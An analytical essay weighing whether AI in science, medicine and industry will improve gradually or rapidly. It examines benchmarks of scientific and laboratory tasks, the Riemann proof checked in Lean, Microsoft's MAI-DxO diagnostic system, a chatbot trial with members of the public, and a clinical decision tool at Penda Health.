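# Whether AI for science, medicine and industry needs slow foundational work

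## What the question asks and the argument behind it

Domain-specific AI is artificial intelligence used for the specialised tasks of one field, such as predicting the shape of a protein, reading a scan or tuning a chemical plant. Researchers disagree about how fast it will improve, and both sides could cite evidence from autumn 2026. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Alpöge had found it working with Anthropic's model Claude, as Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Yet as of October no drug discovered or designed by AI had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

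Many researchers think AI's progress in most of science, medicine and industry will look more like its progress in drug development than in mathematics. They think AI will work reliably in laboratories, clinics and factories only after years of foundational work on the data sets, measuring methods, agreed tests, theory and new model designs needed before anyone can build a useful model or trust it. Others expect large general-purpose models to become reliable in these settings within a few years.

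Checking explains part of the contrast. Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can confirm every step of a mathematical argument. The proof ran to 17 million lines, far more than anyone could read, but volunteers confirmed it in about a day. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code and that two independent tools established that the theorem it proved was exactly the Riemann hypothesis. Several separate programs then checked the logic. A task like this, whose answer people can check quickly and with little effort, is called a verifiable task.

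Nothing comparable exists for a drug. Somebody has to make the compound, give it to patients and wait. These are physical steps, meaning that they need matter, machines, patients or time, and not only computation. Researchers usually settle whether a drug works with a randomised trial, an experiment that assigns people by chance to get the treatment or go without, so that doctors can credit any difference in outcome to the treatment. Researchers can test an AI tool the same way, by assigning doctors or whole hospitals by chance to use it or not.

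The quick check of the Riemann proof, the showpiece for fast progress, also relied on groundwork. Some of it was laid beforehand and some in the same year. Before a computer could check the proof, somebody had to state the Riemann hypothesis in Lean. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes that work, which added the theory of the Riemann zeta function to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became so good at finding bugs in 2026 that proof checkers needed proofs of correctness. Breitner had only just created such a checker when the Riemann proof appeared.

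### Three kinds of model

A general model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6, is a large model trained on broad text, code and images and used for many tasks. An adapted model is a general model trained further on the text or tasks of a single field. One example is GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI offers to life-science organisations. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026) presents it as a tool for medicinal chemistry, genomics and laboratory work. OpenAI described a successor on 30 October in its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026).

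A specialised predictor is narrower. Researchers build it to predict one kind of scientific quantity from their field's data. AlphaFold, for example, takes a protein's amino acid sequence and returns its three-dimensional shape, but users cannot discuss the result with it or ask it what to do next. Manyika (2026) reports in *Introductory Notes*, the opening essay of an issue of the journal *Dædalus* on AI and science, that AlphaFold's developers have released over 200 million predicted structures and that more than 3.3 million scientists have used them.

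The line between jobs that general models can do and jobs that need a specialised predictor has become harder to draw. Designing a protein that binds to a chosen target used to require purpose-built systems, such as those of David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In November 2026 OpenAI's researchers had general models do it by reasoning and writing code. Their paper, *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, reports that laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets. Researchers therefore have to test whether a job needs a specialised predictor, and the answer can change from one year to the next.

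### What the foundational work consists of

Most statements of the slow view begin with data. Hahnel, in *The data foundation for natural law models*, traces successful specialised predictors back to data sets that already existed, and argues that in most fields the ability to build a model at all depends on the data. Hahnel works for Digital Science, a company that sells data tools, so the emphasis is unsurprising, but the problem is real. In the surveys Hahnel cites, 85% of researchers call open data important for science, but fewer than 30% say that their own data fully meet the FAIR standard (findable, accessible, interoperable, reusable). Some of the delay is clerical, because results sit in PDFs and in companies' private databases. Data on cells are harder to fix. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) quotes the biotech writer Derek Lowe, who says "We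 don't know how to clean this stuff up" and is not sure that anyone can. Where published results are wrong, somebody has to run the experiments again.

Measurement limits what any data set can contain. The physicist Tess Smidt points out in the *Dædalus* issue that physicists wait decades for instruments such as synchrotrons or the gravitational-wave detector LIGO, while AI seems to advance monthly. In drug research the missing instrument is often a disease model, a biological system in the laboratory that mirrors a disease closely enough for experiments on it to be informative. Jack Scannell, whose essay Nolan summarised in a 2023 overview for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), blames the shortage largely on money, because competitors can use the knowledge from a new disease model for free once trials in patients have proved the mechanism it revealed. Better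 software does not strengthen the financial incentive to develop these models.

A field also needs tests that its members accept. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Writing one is slow when somebody must first establish the right answers by experiment, or when specialists disagree about what a right answer is. Hahnel, drawing on an analysis by the company Phylo, describes a further problem in biology, where a flawed analysis can look plausible and affect a research project for months before anyone notices. Phylo's benchmark therefore grades the steps of an analysis (how the AI handled the data, which statistics it chose) as well as the final answer.

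Even a sound benchmark can mislead because of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the cases it is used on. The clearest example is climate projection, where a model trained on past weather has no records of the warmer atmosphere of 2080, and nobody can collect them in advance. Anna Michalak and John Platt, also in *Dædalus*, count such long-term projection as part of an "intractable frontier" where learning from data alone fails.

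Theory and new model designs are the hardest work to schedule, since nobody can say when an idea will arrive. The researchers whom Manyika surveys disagree about which ideas are missing. Carla Gomes builds scientific principles into neural networks because she holds that models which learn only from data can violate those principles and perform poorly outside the range of that data. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, draws the opposite conclusion from the history of AI. His "bitter lesson" is that each time researchers built human knowledge into their systems, it helped for a while and then held progress back. Sutton also calls large language models a dead end on their own, because they do not learn by interacting with the world, although people often cite him in favour of making them ever larger. Incentives may also slow foundational work. The OECD complained in 2023 that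 researchers in language processing had little reason to attempt the speculative work that breakthroughs may need.

### Three clocks, and what "gradual" and "rapid" mean

Much of the dispute lacks dates or quantities, or uses quantities that do little to resolve it. In *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*, Dogum is "highly doubtful" that AI will cure most diseases within ten years, but someone who agrees could still expect twice as many new medicines a year.

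It also matters whether the speaker is timing model capability, discoveries or benefit in use. Model capability improves when a system does the field's tasks better on cases it has not seen. A discovery counts once other people confirm it, for instance by making a predicted material and measuring it. Benefit in use increases only when patients get the treatment or a factory runs better.

A drug's discovery and the regulatory decision on it can be years apart. Chemists identified the psoriasis drug zasocitinib in 2020 with the help of physics simulation and machine learning, and the FDA's decision is due in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). (The head of research at Nimbus, the company that found it, rejects the label "discovered by AI".) The supplement to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a paper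 in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, also distinguishes finding a molecule that binds to a target from finding a drug, and notes that the search for a binding molecule involves only some of the requirements a drug must meet. OpenAI's protein designs therefore provide rather little evidence about medicines, though they are strong evidence about capability.

Once capability, discoveries and benefit are measured separately, "rapid" and "gradual" can be defined by dates. Progress in a field is rapid in capability if, by the end of 2031, AI does most of the field's specialised tasks as reliably as trained practitioners, on new cases from ordinary work. It is rapid in discoveries if by then the field produces confirmed findings at twice the yearly rate of the early 2020s. It is rapid in benefit if the yearly gain to users, such as the number of new treatments approved, has doubled over the same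 period. Progress on any of these measures is gradual if the field reaches the threshold only after 2036, and a date in between supports neither side. The dates and the factor of two are conventions, but they are definite enough for a prediction to be proved wrong. A field that was already speeding up before AI would need a stricter threshold.

### The five premises

The case for gradual progress runs as follows.

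1. Current models fall well short on the tasks that matter in science, medicine and industry.
2. Larger general models will not close the gap by themselves.
3. Foundational work closes it.
4. That work takes years or decades, even with AI's help.
5. The steps after a working model, such as trials, approval and installation, are slow too.

Therefore progress will be gradual.

Evidence for premise 1 goes out of date quickly. In the *Dædalus* issue, published in early 2026, Manyika judged that AI in mathematics lacked the capacity for deep new insights and served for now as a "prosthetic for human intuition". By November the Lean community was looking forward to explanations of the new ideas in the Riemann proof. Any list of what models cannot do therefore needs a date, and a shortfall from 2024 is weak evidence of what they cannot do at the end of 2026.

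The experts disagree about premise 2. Dario Amodei, a founder of Anthropic, treats it as an empirical fact that today's kind of model, made large enough, will master the causal mechanisms of biology. Ilya Sutskever, a founder of OpenAI, sees diminishing returns to size. Both views are in Manyika's survey. But Amodei adds the condition that the model must observe enough biological data. Where those data do not exist yet, someone who accepts his view about size can still expect a long wait for the experiments that would produce them. Hahnel similarly argues that even if general models overtake specialised ones, people will still need the data sets to train and test them.

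Premise 2 includes the words "by themselves", so it is consistent with a larger model helping with the groundwork, by cleaning records or choosing experiments. Automated laboratories, in which software plans experiments and robots carry them out with little human help, could also speed up the groundwork. If such tools shorten it from decades to a few years, premise 4 is false, even though a larger model alone would still not be enough.

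Premise 5 is about bottlenecks, the steps that limit the speed of a whole process once the other steps get faster. The standard cautionary example is the drug industry, based on Scannell's figures in Nolan's summary. Between 1950 and 2010, DNA sequencing, computational chemistry and other tools spread widely or became orders of magnitude cheaper, while the number of new drugs the FDA approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending fell roughly a hundredfold. Slow steps explain only part of this fall, and Scannell puts most weight on the growing stock of cheap, effective older drugs, which a new one has to beat. Still, the fall shows that large gains in some steps of research can leave the output of the whole no better.

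The argument does not need all five premises, and which ones it needs depends on what is being timed. If foundational work does not close the gap, premise 3 is false, but progress is then even slower and the conclusion still holds, unless another route opens. Premise 3 therefore matters more to whoever is paying for the data sets than to the forecast. If trials and installation are quick, premise 5 is false, but benefit still has to wait for a working model, and the first four premises imply that this wait will be long.

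Premises 1, 2 and 4 are easier to challenge. The forecast of gradual progress in capability is wrong if models already do the work, if larger ones soon will, or if people can lay the groundwork in a few years. Only premise 5 would then support expecting gradual progress, and it concerns benefits and the discoveries that need slow experiments to confirm. A person could consistently expect excellent medical models by 2030 and few extra cures before 2040. To show that patients will see rapid progress, an opponent must refute premise 5 as well as one of premises 1, 2 and 4.

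The answer need not be the same for every field. Manyika observes that many of AI's advances have come on problems with abundant data, while fields with sparse data or shifting, chaotic behaviour remain hard. Fields also differ in how quickly results can be checked. In mathematics, models already produce major results and a check can take a day, so premises 1 and 5 apply only weakly there. A drug for a disease that unfolds over ten years is at the other extreme, because even a perfect prediction would still have to be tested in a trial.

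## How far general models fall short in scientific work

The first premise in the case for gradual progress is that current models fall well short. This is true of some scientific tasks and false of others. Models do best where a computer can check the answer, worse when a task depends on messy measurements, and worst when the task is to decide what to do next.

### Proofs and set problems

The premise no longer holds in formal proof. Two months before the Riemann proof, OpenAI's system settled whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, allow a three-dimensional flow to reach infinite speed in a finite time. *AI科研成果井喷，人类科学家何为* (2026), an article in the Chinese current-affairs magazine 半月谈, reports that about 10,000 AI agents searched in parallel for some 88 hours, and that writing the result in Lean took another 17.

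Models have also caught up on set problems, where the question contains everything needed for the answer. GPQA is a multiple-choice science test that PhD-level experts wrote so that a web search would not reveal the answers. GPT-4 scored 39% on it in November 2023, against 70% for experts, and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) lists scores on GPQA's Diamond subset as of August 2026, and the highest is 94.1%, for GPT-5.6 Sol. Every strong model now scores above 90%, so GPQA no longer distinguishes between them.

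OpenAI's researchers therefore wrote a harder benchmark, *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), published in January, with two sets of questions in physics, chemistry and biology. For the Olympiad set, 42 former medallists and coaches from the international science olympiads wrote problems whose answer is a number, a formula or a short phrase. One problem gives the results of two experiments on a gene and asks what controls how cells splice its RNA. The answer is the speed of the enzyme that copies the gene. For the Research set, 45 scientists, from doctoral candidates to professors, wrote problems like those in their own work, each of which should take at least three to five hours. One asks how changing certain nitrogen atoms in a ring-shaped dye molecule alters its electronic structure, colour and reactivity. Each Research problem is marked out of ten, with credit for intermediate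 steps, and an answer needs seven points to count as a success.

GPT-5.2 had the top scores, with 77% on the Olympiad set and 25% on the Research set, but the older GPT-5 also scored 25% on Research. Part of the gap between the two sets comes from the marking, because a Research answer that earns six points out of ten counts as a failure. Scores are also low partly because Wang and colleagues discarded or rewrote questions that OpenAI's own models answered well. But they filtered both sets this way, and GPT-5.2 still scored about three times as high on the closed Olympiad questions as on the open Research ones.

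### Analysing data

In a July 2026 benchmark paper, *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?*, Shi, Ren and colleagues sort questions about data into six types of reasoning, from descriptive (summarise these measurements) to mechanistic (explain the process that produced them). They generated 50 artificial data sets from hidden chains of equations, so that a program could work out the right answers, and added 527 questions on real data. Every question came in two forms, multiple choice with four options, and open-ended.

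On the artificial data, GPT-5.4 had the best overall score on the open questions, 58.3%, and scored 66.6% when given answer options. It answered 95% of the open descriptive questions correctly. On mechanistic questions, it scored 83% with options and 47% without. Guessing explains little of that gap, since a model that could answer about 77% of the questions without guessing, and picked at random from four options on the rest, would score 83%.

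Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that a model given answer options only has to recognise a plausible mechanism. Without options, it has to construct one by working out which variables matter, which ones affect which, and through what intermediate steps. When models failed on mechanistic questions, their first mistake was most often a wrong relationship between variables. Across the whole test, the stronger models usually picked the right variables but then chose the wrong method or misdescribed how the variables were connected.

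Two of the results suggest that this is not a fixed limit. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, scored 70% on the open mechanistic questions, far above GPT-5.4. A small Llama model with 8 billion parameters went from 5% to 55% on all the open questions after training on similar questions from the same benchmark. Some of the shortfall therefore comes from unfamiliarity with a form of question, which training on a few thousand examples can fix.

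Scores vary more widely when agents work through data files over many steps. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* describes BioMysteryBench as a test of biological tasks with verifiable answers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led that benchmark with 81.1% on 5 November 2026, according to Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026). Edison Scientific's BixBench3 sets a broader task, in which agents redo the analyses of whole published studies and a program compares their 138 output files with the originals. Gemini 4 Argon led BixBench3 in October with 0.523 out of 1.

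*GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026) is harder still. In its 129 problems in genomics and medicine, each decision depends on earlier ones, and a plausible wrong choice changes the result. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 28.7% of the problems in June. Such chains of decisions are difficult because errors add up. An agent that gets each of ten decisions right 90% of the time will get all ten right only about 35% of the time, if its errors are independent and nobody catches them.

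### Laboratory protocols and raw results

Models can already improve a protocol, the written procedure for an experiment, when success is easy to count. OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* describes a case from December 2025 in which the aim was to get more bacteria to take up a piece of DNA and grow into colonies. GPT-5 proposed eight to ten versions of the reaction at a time, human scientists carried them out and counted the colonies, and the best results went into the next round. The final protocol was 79 times as efficient as the original.

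In a 2025 study, access to language models did not make novices more successful at laboratory work, and many people attributed this to a lack of hands-on skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice (*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, 2026). They also found that models from 2026 were more accurate, so the 2025 study is a poor guide to what current models can do.

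On 6 November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, a benchmark of 100 routine tasks based on raw data from a wet lab (one that works with biological samples). OpenAI built it because earlier benchmarks use images selected for scientific papers, which leave out much of the failure and ambiguity of daily work. The tasks come from real experiments at Ligo, a company that designs enzymes. An agent gets photographs of gels and bacterial plates, microscope images or instrument readings, and has to interpret them, spot mistakes and judge whether the evidence supports a conclusion.

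GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points at a high reasoning setting. *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech深科技, describes two of its failures. In one task, the model had to choose a bacterial colony based on the pattern of bands its DNA made on a gel. It correctly recognised that there were two patterns but matched them to the wrong samples, so it chose the wrong colony. In another, it had to count the colonies on a plate. It missed some colonies, counted empty spots as colonies and ended up about 12% above the reference count. A technician who made errors like these would need supervision, and OpenAI warns that the higher score does not make the model's judgement reliable in a laboratory.

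Images are a weak point in other tests too. OpenAI's adapted model GPT-Rosalind had the best pass rate in June on the 750 tasks of *LifeSciBench*, at 36.1%. LabCritics' *LifeSciBench* breaks the results down into 45.1% for text-only tasks and 28.1% for tasks with figures or files. The weakness has also appeared outside biology. The research group Epoch AI tracks a visual test in which models must find the assembly mistake in a photograph of IKEA furniture. To do this, a model has to work out a three-dimensional structure from a flat image and compare it with the correct one. Earlier models consistently struggled with such comparisons, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026).

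But perception is improving quickly. The best score on the furniture test rose from 28% in November 2025 to about 80% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to gen-ai.news. If misreading images were the only problem models had in the laboratory, that problem might be solved soon.

### Choosing the next experiment

Deciding what to do with the results looks harder. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tests AI agents on 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories. It gives the agents everything the scientists had at the time, withholds what the scientists decided, and grades the agents' answers against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria per task. In September, GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%.

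In one task, the records covered four treatments that kill cells. Fifteen minutes after exposure, one compound had activated the NF-κB signalling pathway much more strongly than the other three. The records didn't show whether this signal kills the cells or only accompanies their death. The agents had to propose the next two experiments in order of priority. Four of the five designed a test of whether NF-κB drives the deaths, but ranked it second. When Reilly and colleagues added the sentence "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander" to the instructions and ran the task again, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 4 of 20 criteria to 15.

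Most of the agents had the relevant biological knowledge and could design the right experiment, but did not take into account that everything else depended on its result. Across the benchmark, agents met 47% of the criteria that required them to identify something and 21% of those that required them to choose, commit or rank. None met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

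Reilly and colleagues correctly stress that their hints added no biology, but a person who can supply the sentence about causes and bystanders has already done a good part of the scientist's job. The results also call for caution because the team ran each hinted task only once, their company sells this kind of data to AI developers, and they marked answers against the laboratory's actual decision, which may not always have been right.

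A second test, AISLE (AI Scientists' Last Exam), let models act on their choices. A team from 13 research groups connected seven models to two automated laboratories, according to DeepTech深科技. A model proposed a recipe, machines mixed it, sensors returned the measurement and the model decided what to try next, usually for 12 rounds. The models ran 4,079 real experiments. In one task, they had to match a target colour by mixing up to eight ingredients. None of the 54 runs with eight ingredients met the strict standard. GPT-5.5 scored 90.7 for optimisation in a simulated laboratory and 16.5 in the real ones.

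The team also made the pipettes drift without telling the models. In 20 such runs, the models got back to the target in 12. In one run, Claude repeated an old recipe, got a different result and correctly concluded that the equipment had changed. But it kept combining measurements from before and after the change, and recovered only in the last round. Kimi noticed the same kind of mismatch, put it down to noise and never recovered. An experienced technician would throw out the old measurements or recalibrate. None of this needs advanced chemistry, so the failure is more worrying than a low score on a hard exam.

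### Choosing what to study

Few benchmarks test whether a model can find a question worth asking, so the evidence here comes mostly from scientists' own accounts. The most detailed is *Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026), written for Anthropic by Matthew Schwartz, a theoretical physicist at Harvard. Schwartz supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a real calculation without touching a file himself. The work took two weeks instead of the usual year and went through more than 110 drafts, but Claude made sloppy errors that Schwartz had to catch. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Anthropic Demonstrates AI's Capacity for Frontier Theoretical Physics* quotes Schwartz as saying that AI "is not doing end-to-end science yet" and that models lack "taste".

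By October, Schwartz had stopped pushing Claude through problems that a physicist would pick and was letting it look for "Claude-shaped" ones, which suit what current models do well. These turned out to be long exact calculations (Schwartz, 2026, *Claude-shaped science*). Schwartz and Claude built a toolkit for them called BootLoops, and Claude then searched other sciences for places to use it. It found connections to ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. Many were technically correct but not very interesting until specialists in those fields steered the work towards questions they cared about.

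The ecology case is an example of such a problem, because the theory, the equation and the data already existed and only the computation was missing. In 2005 Rampal Etienne wrote an equation for testing the theory that chance alone explains the changing mix of tree species in a forest, but for twenty years it took too much computation to use at scale. Zinner (2026) reports in *The Grind Makes the Scientist* that BootLoops applied the equation to tree counts from Barro Colorado Island in Panama and found the mix changing 4.5 times faster than the theory allows.

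Matt von Hippel, a former physicist who now writes about science, set AI companies a similar challenge, a calculation in particle theory that experts knew how to do in principle but that seemed out of reach in practice. *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026) reports that the answer arrived within a month, at a cost of about $1,000. On the blog 4gravitons, von Hippel called it a significant next step in an existing research programme, but little evidence of whether AI can make field-defining breakthroughs. In *AI and practice of theoretical physics* (2026), a reply to Schwartz's first essay, a physics blogger reports that a colleague found such tools much less effective on barely explored problems in higher dimensions.

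Yang, Yin and Wu (2026), in *Discovery Foundation Models*, argue more generally that models are competent once people have fixed the structure of the research, and much weaker when progress means changing it. They describe an ordinary task as having five parts, which are the problem, the way of representing it, the goal, the tools and the method of judging answers. A model searches for a solution while all five stay fixed. But if two explanations fit every observation because the instrument cannot distinguish them, producing more explanations will not help, and someone has to change the measurement. Battleday and Gershman (2024), in *Artificial intelligence for science*, drew a similar distinction, calling the solution of problems set in advance the "easy problem" of science and finding the problem the hard one.

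Yang and colleagues are proposing their own system to fill this gap, and their claim is too broad. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a large number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to 半月谈, in May 2026 an OpenAI model used methods from algebraic number theory to beat the construction that mathematicians had long thought close to the best possible. In the terms of the formula, the model found a new representation of the question (R), while the problem (P) and the standard of proof (V) stayed fixed. The evidence supports the narrower claim that models can be very inventive when they have a clear question and a trustworthy check, both of which laboratory science often lacks.

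### Rising scores

Anyone who doubts the first premise can reply that these scores will be out of date by spring. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's strongest model in June 2026, scored 43.8% on BioBasicsBench. GPT-6 Astra, which was available by late September, scored 66.7%, a gain of 23 points. At that pace, models would reach the maximum score within a year.

But the same change of model raised the score on BixBench3, which involves redoing published studies, only from 0.480 to 0.492. Gel reading improved about twenty times as much, though both tasks are part of ordinary biology. The highest achievable score on BixBench3 may be well below 1, since a competent analyst could make different choices from those in the original paper. Whatever the reason, improvement on one kind of scientific task does not reliably predict improvement on another.

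Benchmark design also exaggerates both how far models fall short and how quickly they improve. FrontierScience and LabBench reworked or removed questions that models found easy, so low first scores were partly a result of how the questions were selected. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* reports that GPT-5 scored below 5% on the original GeneBench and that later models did much better. OpenAI then replaced it with a harder version, on which the best score was again low, at under a third.

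A gap on a benchmark also doesn't measure how much a model helps a scientist who checks its work. Claude Opus 4.5 could not have written Schwartz's paper alone, but with Schwartz correcting it, the paper took two weeks instead of a year. Schwartz could recognise a wrong answer in that field, but in a laboratory where nobody has noticed that the pipettes have drifted out of calibration, the person checking the model may be working from the same bad measurements.

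## Medical AI in examinations, simulated cases and real clinics

Researchers can test the first premise in medicine with five kinds of evidence, listed here from least to most like real care: examination questions, simulated cases, conversations with members of the public, use by clinicians, and patient outcomes. Tests closer to real care are usually slower and more expensive to run. Language models do better than doctors on the tests furthest from real care, but results from the closest ones are mixed or missing.

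### Examination questions and written cases

Examination questions test whether a model knows medicine, but they leave out much of a doctor's work, because the question writer has already supplied the patient's history, picked out the relevant findings and usually put the right answer among the options. Dominic King, who runs the health unit at Microsoft AI, thinks models have more or less mastered such questions. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," he says in The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026).

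In a harder test, published in *Science* in spring 2026, researchers gave OpenAI's o1, by then an old model, the real hospital records of emergency patients. Its diagnosis was right or nearly right in 67% of cases, against 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). The medical reference service epocrates recommends that doctors use such models only for second opinions until the models have been tested on new patients as they arrive (*Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks*, 2026).

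Much of an emergency doctor's job is to work out who is in danger and what to do next, often before anyone knows the final diagnosis. These scores therefore don't mean that emergency doctors treat nearly half their patients wrongly. David Reich, chief clinical officer of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, calls the model "quite accurate, possibly ready for prime time" in The Public's Radio's *In real world test an AI model did better than ER doctors*. But he also notes that reaching a tricky diagnosis is not the same as improving care.

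### How MAI-DxO works through a simulated case

These tests give the model the facts, but in a simulated case it has to ask for them. Microsoft built its MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) to do this, using a set of instructions wrapped around a general model with no extra training on medical text. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and tests it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

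1. MAI-DxO receives two or three sentences about a patient, such as a 29-year-old woman with a sore throat and bleeding around the tonsils that antibiotics have not relieved.
2. One general model plays five doctors. The first keeps a list of the three likeliest diseases, with probabilities. The second picks up to three tests that would best tell them apart. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the fifth checks the panel's work for mistakes.
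3. The panel agrees on one of three actions: ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis.
4. A separate language model, called the gatekeeper, holds the full case file and reveals only what the panel asked for. If the original doctors never ran a test, the gatekeeper makes up a result that fits the rest of the case.
5. The panel revises its probabilities and goes round again until it is confident enough to commit. Another model then compares the diagnosis with the published one, and accepts it if the patient's treatment would be largely the same. Each visit costs $300, and each test adds its price at a large American health system.

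One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, without the panel, focused on a bad reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO included poisons available in the hospital among the possible causes from the first round, and asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests. The simulated patient admitted drinking it and a blood test confirmed it, at a total cost of $795.

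Most of the accuracy came from the general model. On its own, o3 solved 78.6% of the cases at an average cost of $7,850. With the panel and no budget limit, it solved 81.9% at $4,735, so for a strong model the panel mainly saved money. Weaker models gained more accuracy from it.

The newer study appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026, and Microsoft announced it in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. MAI-DxO solved 83% of the journal cases. Physicians solved 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On a second set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO solved 80% and physicians solved 47%. Its lead shrank from 47 percentage points to 33 but remained large. The second set matters more for the first premise because it answers the objection that MAI-DxO is good only at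 rare puzzles.

The comparison still put the doctors at a disadvantage. All 21 in the 2025 version were generalists, who in practice would refer many of the journal cases to a specialist, and the 2026 study did not include specialist teams either.

Simulated cases also omit the difficulties of working with a real patient. The gatekeeper gives its findings in clinical language, whereas real patients forget symptoms, misunderstand questions and withhold embarrassing facts. Simulated tests cause no pain and give results at once. Because every patient in the journal cases was ill, Nori and colleagues could not measure how often MAI-DxO would wrongly diagnose a healthy person. A system that orders tests for thousands of worried but healthy people could do harm that this benchmark does not measure.

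The case also ends at the diagnosis. *CP-Env* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) simulated a longer route through a hospital, from triage and a specialist's consultation to testing and treatment, with written records passing between the stages. Most models invented facts or lost important details along the way, though GPT-5 already did very well.

In Microsoft's next study, real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with those physicians make independently. EconoTimes reports that Microsoft has given no start date.

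### Conversations with the public

People who consult a chatbot at home decide for themselves what to tell it and what to do with the answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested the effect of this in a randomised experiment with 1,298 UK adults (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, *Nature Medicine*, 2026).

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or from whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge. Each participant read one or two scenarios as if they were the patient,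 named the conditions they had considered and chose a response.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenario, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right response about as often as the people using the models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

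Information got lost at two points, the first being when people described their symptoms to the model. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the actual conversations, partly because people left things out. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with incomplete information. The person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16.

Participants also had trouble using the advice. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these suggestions were right. In participants' final lists, 39% of the conditions were right, so participants were not very good at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. Some of the advice was also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain to the model in very similar words. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down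 in a dark room.

Neither examination questions nor simulated patients would have revealed this. In several instances a model scored above 80% on examination questions about the conditions in a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the scenario right. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did well in different scenarios from the human participants. That mismatch is a reason for caution about MAI-DxO, whose patients are also simulated.

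The experiment ran from August to October 2024, and all three models are now far out of date. Its participants were also pretending to be ill, which may have made them calmer or less careful than real patients. Current models may well ask better questions, but their examination scores can't establish that, so the experiment has to be repeated with people.

### Use by clinicians

Early results for doctors using language models were disappointing, even though trained clinicians know which facts matter and can recognise bad advice. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model diagnosed only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

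Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has had more success. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs inside the patient record. When the clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis, GPT-4o reviews the notes in the background. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician may ignore. A red warning opens a window that the clinician must read before continuing, but the clinician still makes the decision.

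*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the AI tool. Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, or about one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits. When Penda later phoned the patients, 3.8% in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

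Several of the study's writers work for Penda or OpenAI, which made the model. The reviewers saw only the notes, not the patients, so a tool that merely prompted clinicians to write fuller notes could have improved some ratings without improving care.

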